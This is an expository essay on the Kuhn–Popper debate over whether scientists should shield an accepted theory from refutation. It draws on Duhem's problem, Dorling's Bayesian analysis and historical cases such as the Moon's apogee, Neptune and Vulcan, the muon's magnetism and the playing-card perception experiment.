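# Kuhn's case for protecting a ruling theory from refutation, and Popper's reply

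## What were Kuhn and Popper arguing about?

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics. In the 1960s they disagreed about how scientists should treat the theory their field currently accepts. Popper thought that scientists should try to refute it. Kuhn thought that most of the time they do not try to, and that this is partly why the sciences advance as well as they do. The disagreement bears on what to conclude when, as often happens in research, an experiment does not come out as the theory predicts.

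### Popper: conjecture and refutation

Popper set out his view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in the mid-1930s and in English in 1959. On this view, a scientist guesses at a law rather than deriving it from accumulated observations, deduces from the guess what should happen in a particular case, and then checks whether it does. Popper wanted guesses to be bold, meaning that they rule out a great deal and so run a high risk of turning out false, and he wanted tests that a false guess would probably fail.

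The logical point behind this is that observation can falsify a general law but cannot verify it. Suppose someone conjectures that water always boils at 100 °C. The law covers every pot of water, past and future, so no number of successful tests can prove it; the next pot may boil at a different temperature. But if a climber heats a pot at 3,000 metres and the water boils at about 90 °C, the law is false, assuming that the thermometer works and the water is pure. A better conjecture can then replace it, namely that the boiling point depends on air pressure. This explains the earlier successes as well as the failure, and it yields new predictions, about deep mines and sealed pots, which could also turn out to be false.

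Popper thought this willingness to risk refutation separates science from other pursuits, and that knowledge grows mainly when better theories overthrow accepted ones. In a 1965 paper that Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Kuhn listed some of Popper's favourite examples of tests that challenged major theories. One was the eclipse expedition of 1919. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun bends passing starlight by about twice the amount derivable from Newton's theory, and British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun to test this prediction. Another was Antoine Lavoisier's work on burning metals, which helped to overthrow the chemistry of his day.

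### Kuhn: paradigms and puzzles

Kuhn agreed with more of this than his reputation suggests. In the same paper he noted that both men rejected the idea that science grows by accumulating facts, that both saw new theories replacing older ones incompatible with them, and that both thought observation inseparable from theory. He disputed how often scientists test an accepted theory itself. His own account, set out at length in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes a cycle.

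The cycle begins when a field acquires a paradigm. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of that book, Kuhn (1962) used the word for scientific achievements striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Newton's *Principia* was one. More broadly, a paradigm is the theory, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares at a given time. The model solutions, called exemplars, are concrete solved problems from which students learn how to apply the theory and methods.

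Kuhn's best-developed example is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was basic and repulsion was a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought both were equally basic, but had trouble explaining conduction. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. Several of them tried to bottle it, which led in the 1740s to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar, and this did more than anything else to win over the field. Electricians then stopped arguing about fundamentals and began to build special equipment for narrower and more exact experiments. Yet Franklin's theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn concluded that a new paradigm must seem better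 than its competitors, but "it need not, and in fact never ...".

Once a field has a paradigm, its members spend nearly all their time on what Kuhn called normal science. They take the paradigm for granted and try to extend its scope and precision. In *Normal Science*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler gives the example of determining the constant in Newton's law of gravitation. Other typical work includes refining instruments, bringing predictions closer to measurements and applying the theory to new areas. The paradigm also determines which questions they consider worth asking. In the eighteenth century, physicists followed Newton in taking light to be a stream of particles, so they looked for the pressure that the particles ought to exert on solid bodies, which earlier wave theorists had not done.

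Kuhn called the problems of normal science puzzles, and much of his argument depends on that word. Someone doing a jigsaw assumes that the pieces fit together and accepts that trimming their edges does not count as a solution. A scientist working on a puzzle likewise trusts that it has a solution and that the paradigm's rules allow one to reach it. In Kuhn's examples, a chemist guesses that an unknown sample contains the salt of a rare earth, and a biologist guesses that something in the feed has made the laboratory rats fat. Each then tests the guess, perhaps severely. The chemist is testing the guess about the sample, not chemistry itself. If the guess fails, the chemist tries another or gives up, and colleagues remain as confident in the periodic table as before. Kuhn concluded that tests in normal science ultimately test the scientist. Popper had also described scientists as solvers of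 problems, but he meant difficulties that a theory has run into. Kuhn chose "puzzle" to make nearly the opposite point, that the scientist is in difficulty rather than the theory.

An anomaly is a result that does not fit what the paradigm leads scientists to expect. Most anomalies cause no alarm, but if they are grave enough, or if the field's best scientists repeatedly fail to resolve them, the community may begin to blame the paradigm. Kuhn called such a period of doubt a crisis. During a crisis some scientists turn to extraordinary science, in which they criticise the paradigm and develop rivals to it. Kuhn allowed that these scientists behave much as Popper described. Scientists can view the same discrepancy differently in normal science and in a crisis. Most of Ptolemy's successors regarded the mismatches between his earth-centred astronomy and the sky as puzzles, but Copernicus regarded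 them as evidence against the system. A revolution occurs when a community gives up its paradigm for a rival, and normal science then resumes under the new paradigm.

Kuhn also called paradigms on either side of a revolution "incommensurable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he meant no common measure exists for assessing them. This thesis brought him much of his fame and many of his critics, but it is not needed for his dispute with Popper over normal science, which concerns what scientists do between revolutions.

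### From Utah to London

Kuhn did not develop his account as a reply to Popper. He had heard Popper lecture at Harvard in 1950, but by his own account he had read none of Popper's work before the English translation of 1959, when *Structure* was already in draft. Also in 1959, he first presented some of its main themes at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. The historian of science Mary Jo Nye (2016) recounts in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves* that the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite had alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science education, and that the usual view at the conference was that creative scientists free their minds of prejudice and think "divergently". Kuhn disagreed in his paper, "The Essential Tension". He said that even the greatest scientists almost never set out to make a revolution. They work within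 a consensus that they absorbed as students, from textbooks and set problems, through a "dogmatic initiation in a pre-established tradition". Innovation comes from that work when the tradition breaks down, so Kuhn concluded that a successful scientist must be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast.

Two years later, in July 1961, Kuhn read "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" at a symposium on the history of science in Oxford. The paper came out in 1963 in the proceedings, *Scientific Change*, edited by the historian A. C. Crombie. Kuhn's argument starts from education in a mature science, which gives students a deep commitment to one way of seeing the world and doing research in it. The community itself had reached that commitment only with difficulty. Students are "neither invited nor equipped to evaluate" the tradition they enter, in a phrase Schindler quotes from the paper.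 Kuhn held that a community may exchange its commitment for another but cannot do without one.

He then gave two reasons why productive research needs such a commitment. First, it tells scientists which problems are open and what would count as solving them. Without it, research would have no rules and could not proceed. Second, it makes the profession extremely sensitive to trouble, because when a whole field firmly expects a certain result, a departure from it stands out. Kuhn thought that nearly all fundamental innovations begin from such departures. He admitted that the two functions are in tension and that commitment breeds resistance to new ideas. He did not call this resistance a virtue, but he claimed that no mature science could exist without it.

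The strength of this doctrine depends on what Kuhn meant by "dogma". Schindler thinks he meant deep commitment and confidence that puzzles have solutions, and points out that the paper never calls scientists uncritical. This is a fair reading of the argument, though the paper's title hardly suggests it. Kuhn soon stopped using the word for normal science.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born physical chemist turned philosopher, gave the reply to Kuhn at Oxford. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he had argued that scientists rely on "tacit" knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words and which they learn, like apprentices, by working alongside people who have it. He had also described how scientists set anomalies aside, expecting the accepted framework to one day explain them or explain them away. His reply, which Aaron Milavec (1993) discusses in *If I Join Forces With Mr. Kuhn*, began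 warmly. Polanyi said that others might oppose the paper but he would not, because he had tried for years to draw attention to the same commitment. He then called the paper only a fragment of the new theory of knowledge that was needed. The founders of the Royal Society had taken as their motto a refusal to accept anything on authority. If research in fact depends on accepted belief, someone has to explain what entitles scientists to that belief, and Polanyi thought Kuhn had left this question open. This objection is more serious than his friendly tone suggests, because a belief can organise research very efficiently and still be false, so the objection applies to every defence of commitment based on its usefulness.

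Kuhn acknowledged at the symposium that Polanyi had given the fullest discussion he knew of the side of science that had led him to speak of paradigms. Struan Jacobs argues in *Michael Polanyi and Thomas Kuhn* that Polanyi was a likely source for *Structure*. Kuhn had taught in a Harvard course that included some of Polanyi's writings, and he had heard Polanyi lecture in California in 1958. Polanyi came to suspect that Kuhn had drawn on his work, and resented it. When a colleague of Polanyi's asked Kuhn about this in 1967, Kuhn answered that the books had given him more encouragement than substance, though the lecture on apprenticeship might have helped him towards the idea of exemplars. The evidence establishes that Kuhn knew Polanyi's work, but not which ideas he took from it.

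*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* followed in 1962, before the Oxford paper had reached print, and sold a million copies in Kuhn's lifetime. Popper's followers were among its more sympathetic philosophical readers, but Kuhn had mixed feelings about this because many of them treated the book as a revision of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Kuhn's and Popper's views were compared directly on 13 July 1965, at an international colloquium at Bedford College, London. According to Lakatos and Musgrave, the organisers had planned on three main speakers: Kuhn, his former Berkeley colleague Paul Feyerabend, and Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at Popper's institution. The papers by Feyerabend and Lakatos arrived only after the event, so John Watkins, another philosopher close to Popper, spoke instead, and Popper chaired.

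Kuhn argued that Popper had described all of science as if it were like the rare moments when scientists test a ruling theory. Popper had traced science back to the early Greek philosophers, who freely criticised the foundations of one another's theories of the world. Kuhn accepted this description of the Greeks but replied that they were doing philosophy. He thought astronomy and geometrical optics became sciences when their practitioners stopped debating foundations and began solving puzzles. In a sense, he said, it is "the abandonment of critical discourse that marks the transition to a science". This contradicted Popper's view that critical discussion is the only practicable way to expand knowledge. Popper replied in a paper called "Normal Science and its Dangers".

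The exchange reached most readers through the 1970 volume, which its editors described as a reconstruction and expansion of the discussion. It prints Kuhn's opening paper essentially as he read it and Popper's with slight changes, but Lakatos and Feyerabend finished their contributions, and Kuhn his closing reply, only in 1969. Some of the positions are therefore four years older than others, and the later ones were written with knowledge of the earlier ones.

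### The claims in dispute

Two of Kuhn's claims should be judged separately, because a reader can accept either without the other. The first is that scientists should not abandon a theory over its first failures, because applying a theory to nature is hard, every theory has cases it has not yet solved, and an early failure usually reflects on the person who applied the theory. The second is that normal science, though it does not aim at novelty, is better than any other kind of research at exposing what a paradigm cannot handle. Someone might agree that a young theory deserves patience and still doubt that a whole field should work on it alone, since people working on a rival might find its faults sooner.

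## Why not reject a theory at its first failure?

Kuhn's case for patience starts from how little a new theory can do when scientists first accept it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) called a paradigm's early success "largely a promise of success". At that point nobody has worked out most of its applications, and doing so may take instruments and mathematics that do not yet exist.

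### The labour of applying a theory

Kuhn's main illustration is Newton's *Principia* of 1687. From his laws of motion and gravitation, Newton derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion, some irregularities in the Moon's path, and a few results about pendulums and tides. Kuhn knew of no other work that had increased both the scope and the precision of research so much at once. But these were few results for laws that were supposed to hold everywhere, and many rested on simplifications. Newton treated a pendulum's bob as if all its mass sat at one point, and he mostly ignored air resistance. To derive Kepler's laws, he ignored the planets' pull on one another. His theory implies that this pull makes them stray slightly from Kepler's ellipses, and telescopes showed that they do. So a mismatch between the simple calculation and an astronomer's observations did not count against Newton's theory.

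Experimenters had just as much to do. No one clearly demonstrated Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, in the laboratory until George Atwood invented a machine for the purpose almost a century later. Henry Cavendish measured the strength of gravity only in the 1790s. Experimenters who measured electrical forces with an ordinary pan balance found no consistent pattern. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who already expected a simple law for the force between small charged bodies, built special apparatus and found one. Someone who accepted the pan-balance results might have concluded that no such law existed.

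In the book's twelfth chapter, where he discussed Popper by name, Kuhn argued that no theory ever solves all the puzzles its users face at a given time, and that its solutions are often imperfect. If every misfit justified rejection, "all theories ought to be rejected at all times". A follower of Popper could answer that only a severe misfit should count. Kuhn replied that this would require a measure of severity, and he expected anyone devising one to meet the same difficulties as the philosophers who had tried to calculate how probable theories are. He thought it more sensible to ask which of two competing theories fits the facts better.

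The first half of this argument refutes the crude rule that a theory should be rejected at its first failure, though Popper did not hold a rule that crude. The second half is weaker, because physicists can often calculate how unlikely a discrepancy would be if chance measurement errors alone had caused it. But that calculation does not identify which of their assumptions is wrong.

In the eighth chapter, *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn added that scientists eventually resolve most discrepancies, often through work done for another purpose. Newton's figure for the speed of sound was about 15 per cent too low, and the error remained until experiments on heat showed that sound waves warm the air they compress. A scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would seldom finish anything important. Kuhn also claimed that anyone who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has given up science,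 and that colleagues will see such a person as "the carpenter who blames his tools". This is too strong, because people can conclude that a theory is false and still use it for lack of a better one. Some of the astronomers discussed below did roughly that.

### Duhem's problem

Kuhn held that an early failure usually reflects on the scientist. For this to be possible, a prediction must depend on something other than the theory. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had explained why it always does in 1906, some thirty years before Popper, as the philosopher John Worrall points out. Let T be a theory, A the auxiliary assumptions needed to get a prediction out of it, and O the predicted observation. Then:

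- If T and A are both true, O will occur.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

The conclusion doesn't tell us whether T, A, or both are false. In the boiling water example, A included the assumptions that the thermometer worked and the water was pure. In astronomy, A includes the assumed masses of the planets, as well as the assumptions that the telescope is accurate, that there are no undiscovered bodies nearby, and that whatever the mathematician left out of the calculation is small.

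A physicist who blames the theory (T) for a failed prediction is therefore relying on the other assumptions behind the prediction (A). Duhem wrote of such a physicist that "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). The same holds for a physicist who blames A and relies on T. Logic gives the theory no advantage, so Kuhn needs a further premise, that scientists usually have better reason to trust an established theory than to trust everything else that went into the prediction.

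### A worked example

Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science at Amsterdam, tried in 1979 to use probabilities to show how this premise could work. His example was a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon, which seemed to have been speeding up very gradually for centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace had apparently derived this acceleration from Newton's theory, and astronomers counted it as a triumph. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) observed that many commentators, after reading Kuhn and others, saw such reactions as dogmatic, but he argued that this one was rational.

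Let T be the relevant part of Newton's theory. Let A be the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else changes the Earth's rate of rotation enough to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, days get longer, and the Moon appears to move farther each day.) Let E be the Moon's observed acceleration, which T and A together exclude. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time gave T a probability of 0.9 and A 0.6, and treated them as independent. The astronomer also had to judge how probable E was for each of the four combinations of T and A being true or false.

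| Case | Probability before | Probability of E in this case | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01800 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00200 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.02006 | 1.000 |

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the last column by dividing each product by their sum. The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The astronomer in this example was willing to doubt Newton throughout, but the failed prediction provided almost no reason to do so.

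The result depends less on T's high starting probability than on the probability of only 0.001 that Dorling gave E if T is false and A is true. When he started A at 0.99 instead of 0.6, T fell to 0.75 and A to 0.165. When he started T at only 0.6 and A at 0.9, T fell to 0.56 and A to 0.067, so the failure still counted almost entirely against A, although A began as the more probable of the two. Dorling chose 0.001 because he thought that nearly all serious rivals to Newton's theory also failed to predict the acceleration. If the rivals had predicted it fairly well, so that this probability was 0.5, T would drop from 0.9 to 0.36 and A would stay at 0.6. Dorling gave Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism as a case of this kind. Rival theories could easily account for the rise that took place, so the failure did count heavily against Marx's theory.

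This dependence on rivals is awkward for Kuhn. If scientists in a field put little work into alternatives to their paradigm, they may think an anomaly is improbable under every other theory only because nobody has developed one that predicts it.

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects to the whole approach. She points out that swapping the numbers for T and A makes the same calculation count against the theory instead of the assumption. The calculation therefore describes how people with certain beliefs would reason, but doesn't show that those beliefs are warranted. She also notes that a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of. Dorling defends his numbers as historically plausible and argues that moderate changes to them don't change the pattern. Hartmann (2024), himself a Bayesian, thinks such methods are more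 useful for analysing scientific reasoning than for reconstructing history, and doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

Mayo describes the case more cautiously. Nobody had put A through a severe test, meaning one that it would probably have failed if it were false. The astronomers therefore had no good ground for condemning Newton's theory or for declaring A false. To declare A false, they needed separate evidence that tidal friction slows the Earth. Her account of what they could justifiably conclude seems better, since a fall to 0.003 is a lot to infer from one failed prediction. On either account, an astronomer could keep Newton's theory without being dogmatic.

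### The Moon's apogee

Kuhn uses an earlier puzzle about the Moon as an example of justified patience. The Moon travels round the Earth in a rough ellipse, which slowly turns, so that its farthest point from the Earth, the apogee, makes a full circuit in about nine years. Newton attributed this motion to the pull of the Sun but could account for only about half of it. In the 1740s three of Europe's best mathematicians, Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert, tried newer methods and could also account for only about half. *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022) gives the calculated advance as 1°31′28″ for each revolution of the Moon, which meant a full circuit in 18 years.

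On 15 November 1747 Clairaut told a public session of the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law could not explain the motion. He proposed adding a term to the inverse-square force that would matter at the Moon's distance from the Earth but nearly vanish at the Sun's distance. Bodenmann (2010) describes the reaction in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*. Euler agreed that the law seemed inadequate, but objected that Clairaut's term would be too large for Mercury, which orbits close to the Sun. D'Alembert suggested a magnetic force was also acting on the Moon. According to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015), he kept the inverse-square law because it had succeeded with other irregularities in the Moon's motion. In Duhem's terms, Clairaut and Euler wrongly blamed T, while d'Alembert wrongly blamed the auxiliary assumption that only gravity was at work.

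The fault lay in their approximations. The equations for three bodies that attract one another have no general exact solution, so mathematicians approach the answer through a series of corrections that they expect to shrink quickly. In modern notation, let m be the length of the month divided by the length of the year, about 0.075. The fraction of a full circuit that the apogee advances in each revolution is then approximately

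(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + …

The first term gives about 1.5°. The second adds about 1.1°, which is large given how small m is, because the coefficient of m³ is more than nine times that of m². Later terms supply most of the remaining difference from the observed 3°. Clairaut had neglected such higher terms. On 17 May 1749 he announced that he could now explain the apogee with Newton's law unchanged, and Kol (2025), in *The simplest complexity*, notes that the higher correction removed most of the discrepancy.

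Kuhn was right that patience worked here. But Bodenmann's account contradicts his claim that no one took the proposals to change Newton's law very seriously. Clairaut defended his new term in print and in letters across Europe. After Clairaut's retraction, Euler still thought the law needed correcting, and he persuaded the St Petersburg Academy to offer a prize for settling whether Newton's theory could account for every irregularity in the Moon's motion. Clairaut's entry won, after Euler had spent March 1751 checking its calculations. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian whom Kuhn cites on this episode, wrote that Clairaut found the answer while tracing the consequences of his modified law.

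The naturalist Buffon, by contrast, defended the inverse-square law on metaphysical grounds and refused to consider changing it. He was right about the law, but he contributed nothing to the mathematics. The solution came from someone who had publicly said that Newton was mistaken.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the decades after William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the planet strayed from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier on the proposed explanations. Some people suggested resistance from the ether, a large satellite or an unknown planet, and some even wondered whether the law of gravitation held strictly so far from the Sun. Le Verrier complained that they offered no argument for any of these. He took up the idea of an unknown planet and calculated where it would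 have to be.

Le Verrier's French colleagues showed little interest, so he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846, according to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026), and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. The false assumption was that astronomers already knew every body with a noticeable pull on Uranus.

Le Verrier had also been working on Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves round, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. He published a provisional theory in 1843, but its predictions did not closely match Mercury's passage in front of the Sun in 1848. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) quotes his comment that astronomers had not yet deduced the consequences of gravitation rigorously enough to tell whether such a disagreement came from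 errors of analysis or from imperfect knowledge of celestial physics. Duhem raised the same problem half a century later. Le Verrier responded to it by improving the analysis.

By 1859 Le Verrier had a much better theory of Mercury's motion, along with 397 observations from Paris and records of 14 passages across the Sun. The pull of the other planets should have moved Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, by 526.7 arcseconds a century (there are 3,600 arcseconds in a degree), but the observed movement was about 38 arcseconds greater. In 1882 Simon Newcomb raised the estimate of this excess to about 43 arcseconds.

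Le Verrier now tried what had worked for Uranus and proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, closer to the Sun than Mercury. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported that he had seen a body cross the face of the Sun on 26 March 1859. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes how Le Verrier visited Lescarbault's home to inspect his instruments and reported favourably to the Academy.

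*Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* reports that Le Verrier kept looking for Vulcan in vain. Other observers also claimed sightings, and astronomers were still searching during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908, but *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that they never found credible evidence.

Changing the law of gravity did not work either. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that gravity would produce the extra 43 arcseconds if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, but the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the missing 43 arcseconds without a new planet, so this time Newton's theory was at fault.

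Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan to explain why a known planet departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. His success with Neptune in 1846 gave astronomers good reason to take Vulcan seriously in 1859, and they had to search to learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. Both proposals were reasonable because each gave astronomers something definite to look for. Lakatos later based a rule for when saving a theory is legitimate on this feature. An astronomer who rejected Newton's theory in 1859 would have been right that it was false, but would have had no better theory to calculate with until general relativity in 1915.

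### The muon's magnetism

A recent case from particle physics was resolved less clearly. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, acts like a tiny magnet. Physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number, about 0.00116592, which they can both measure and calculate from the standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. In 2021, physicists on the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, announced a new measurement. Combined with an older one, it exceeded the prediction by 251 units in the eleventh decimal place, with an uncertainty of 59. The gap was 4.2 times the uncertainty, and new data in 2023 raised it to about five times. Many physicists hoped that unknown particles were responsible.

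However, the prediction relied on a difficult auxiliary calculation of how short-lived quarks affect the muon. Theorists had estimated this effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. Several groups then calculated it directly from the standard model by simulating quarks on a grid of points, and obtained a larger effect. They did not use the muon measurement as an input, so they were not adjusting the answer to fit it. Meanwhile, a new collision experiment in Novosibirsk disagreed with the older ones.

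In May 2025 an international group of theorists adopted the grid calculations and raised the official prediction by 223 units. Fermilab published its final measurement in June 2025. The average of the measurements then agreed with the prediction, exceeding it by only 38 units with an uncertainty of 63.

The standard model survived, but the result was less conclusive than Clairaut's. As of those 2025 results, nobody had explained why the collision experiments disagreed. The uncertainty of the prediction had also grown from 43 units to 62, about four times that of the measurement, so there could still be a smaller discrepancy that the comparison couldn't detect. Such cases don't always end in the theory's favour. Physicists revised their theory of the neutrino after experiments had long detected fewer neutrinos from the Sun than expected.

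### How long to wait

Extending Dorling's calculation gives a rough idea of how long scientists should be patient with a failing theory. Suppose that a theory keeps failing, that each failure involves a different auxiliary assumption, and that the failures are otherwise independent. If each assumption starts with a probability of 0.6, as in the original example, it takes about 75 failures to lower the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.5. If each assumption starts at 0.99, because scientists have already tested it well, the first failure lowers the theory's probability to 0.75, the second to about 0.50 and the third to about 0.25. Scientists deciding whether to doubt a theory should therefore test their auxiliary assumptions separately, as Le Verrier did when he reworked the theory of Mercury before proposing anything new.

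Schindler defends normal science by arguing that a paradigm's past successes justify scientists in keeping it. He considers them pragmatic, not dogmatic, when they tolerate its imperfections, because otherwise they would give up every paradigm before finding out what it could explain. But he thinks they are justified only while the paradigm still has that empirical support and no better alternative is available. Scientists can know whether these conditions hold only if some of them keep checking.

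Refusing to question the theory at all is a different policy. In the calculation, it amounts to giving T a probability of 1 at the start, which no series of failures can lower. The difficulty of applying a theory is a reason to treat early failures as weak evidence that can add up, not a reason to start with a probability of 1.

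## How can research that does not seek novelty find it?

Scientists who keep a theory through its early failures have time to learn what it can do, and Kuhn thought that keeping it was also the best available way to find its limits. He described normal science as "a pursuit not directed to novelties" and admitted that it tends to suppress them at first. He therefore had to explain why people who set out to extend a theory so often end up undermining it.

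### The steps of the argument

Kuhn gave his explanation in about a page at the end of the sixth chapter of *Structure*. With pieces added from the next two chapters, the 1959 Utah talk and a 1961 paper on measurement, it runs as follows:

1. A new paradigm usually explains most of what its users can easily observe. To go further they need special instruments, technical concepts and long training.
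2. They make that investment only if they trust the paradigm to pick out problems that have solutions.
3. Their work is narrow, and it achieves a detail and a closeness of fit between theory and observation that no other kind of research could achieve.
4. Scientists notice that something has gone wrong only if they know what should have happened. The more precise the paradigm and the more it covers, the smaller the departures they can notice.
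5. Most departures come from errors or oversights. Because scientists resist giving up the paradigm, these do not distract them for long, and the departures that survive every attempt to remove them reach the paradigm's core.
6. New theories in a mature science grow out of anomalies of this kind.
7. Normal science therefore prepares the way for the replacement of its own paradigm.

In the Utah talk Kuhn said that research not aimed at novelty is far better suited than any other kind to isolating the trouble spots from which fundamental advances come. In *Structure* he added that resistance to change is also useful, because it ensures that the anomalies that change a paradigm "penetrate existing knowledge to the core".

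Watkins objected to the sixth step. Newton's theory contradicted Kepler's laws of planetary motion, yet astronomers had not been dissatisfied with those laws. Kuhn (1970) answered in *Reflections on My Critics* that Newton's revolution took place in mechanics, which had been in crisis ever since people began to accept that the Earth moves. This is plausible as history, but it makes Kuhn's claim harder to test, because a historian who may choose afterwards which community to examine will nearly always find one that was in trouble.

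### Knowing which numbers to expect

Kuhn worked out the link between expectation and anomaly in his 1961 paper "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science". There he repeated a laboratory joke about a fifth law of thermodynamics, that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result", which gave Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* its title. Results differ from predictions because an instrument can resolve only so many digits and every calculation leaves something out, as Newton's treatment of the pendulum did.

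Physicists therefore look for what Kuhn called reasonable agreement, and the standard depends on the field and the date. In the spectroscopy of Kuhn's day, which measured the wavelengths of light, it meant a match in the first six or eight digits. In theoretical work on the brightness of stars, an answer within a factor of ten was often good enough.

An exact theory also helps people make good measurements. Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, quotes Kuhn's remark that scientists often cannot get numbers that agree with a theory "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield". Coulomb, for example, succeeded where the pan balance had failed. Kuhn also held that scientists inevitably judge an instrument's reliability by whether its results agree with existing theory. This is risky because an experimenter who applies this test too faithfully will keep adjusting the apparatus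 until a real anomaly disappears.

The search for the ether shows how exact work can sharpen a problem. After about 1815 physicists came to accept that light is a wave, and they assumed that it travels through the ether, a medium that fills space. The Earth should then be moving through the ether, and sensitive measurements of light should detect the motion. Experimenters built special equipment to detect it and found nothing. Theorists such as Augustin Fresnel and George Stokes explained this by proposing that moving bodies drag some of the ether along with them. The problem became a crisis only in the 1890s, after physicists had accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and tried to fit the ether into it. Einstein ended the crisis in 1905 with special relativity, which does not need an ether.

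Kuhn contrasted this with the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's criticism of Newton's idea of absolute space two centuries earlier. Leibniz and others came close to showing that absolute position and motion had no function in Newton's system. But they did not connect their criticism with any problem in applying the theory, and physicists took no interest in it until the late nineteenth century. The contrast is among Kuhn's best evidence, because it suggests that even sound criticism of a theory may achieve little until other people have done the detailed work that gives the criticism consequences.

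A hypothetical example shows how resistance could filter out trivial misfits. Suppose a field meets 1,000 discrepancies, 10 caused by a fault in the theory and 990 by mistakes, and each round of checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes. After three rounds, about one mistake is left alongside the 10 real anomalies, so the chance that a surviving discrepancy comes from a fault in the theory has risen from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

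Now suppose the scientists are so attached to the theory that they also explain away half of the real anomalies in each round. After three rounds only one or two of the 10 remain, and the chance that a survivor is real is about 56 per cent. In this example, checking is what removes the false anomalies. Reluctance to give up the theory helps if it makes scientists check more thoroughly, but does harm if it makes them accept poor explanations.

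### The playing-card experiment

Kuhn thought that a psychological experiment showed in miniature how discovery happens. For *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed five playing cards to each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Between one and four of the five were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a black four of hearts or a red six of spades. They showed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, stopping once the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

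On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but had not recognised about a tenth of the trick cards after one second. All but one of the students at some point took a trick card for an ordinary one, for example by calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. One called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Half the students saw red trick cards in compromise colours such as purple, brown or "black in red light". Sixteen became confused at some stage, and one of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

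Students needed much less time to recognize a trick card once they had already seen one. They needed 360 milliseconds if a trick card was the first card they saw, and 420 if they had seen only normal cards before it, a difference small enough to be chance. After one trick card they needed 230 milliseconds for the next, and after two or three they needed 84. Bruner and Postman could not completely separate this effect from practice with the device, though practice on normal cards alone had not helped. The averages also seem inconsistent. Every student's first trick card belongs to one of the two slowest groups, so the overall average for trick cards should be well above the reported 114 milliseconds. It is safer to rely on the order of these numbers than on their size.

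Kuhn offered the playing-card experiment as a model of discovery "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind". It supports his view that expectation delays the recognition of something new, but it cannot show that expectation is also needed to recognise an anomaly, because all the students knew what playing cards look like. To test that claim, the experimenters would have needed a group of people who had never seen a pack. Such people might report a red six of spades correctly at once, without realising it was odd. The students who did best knew the normal pack but had also learned not to trust it, so they were closer to Popper's ideal scientist than to Kuhn's.

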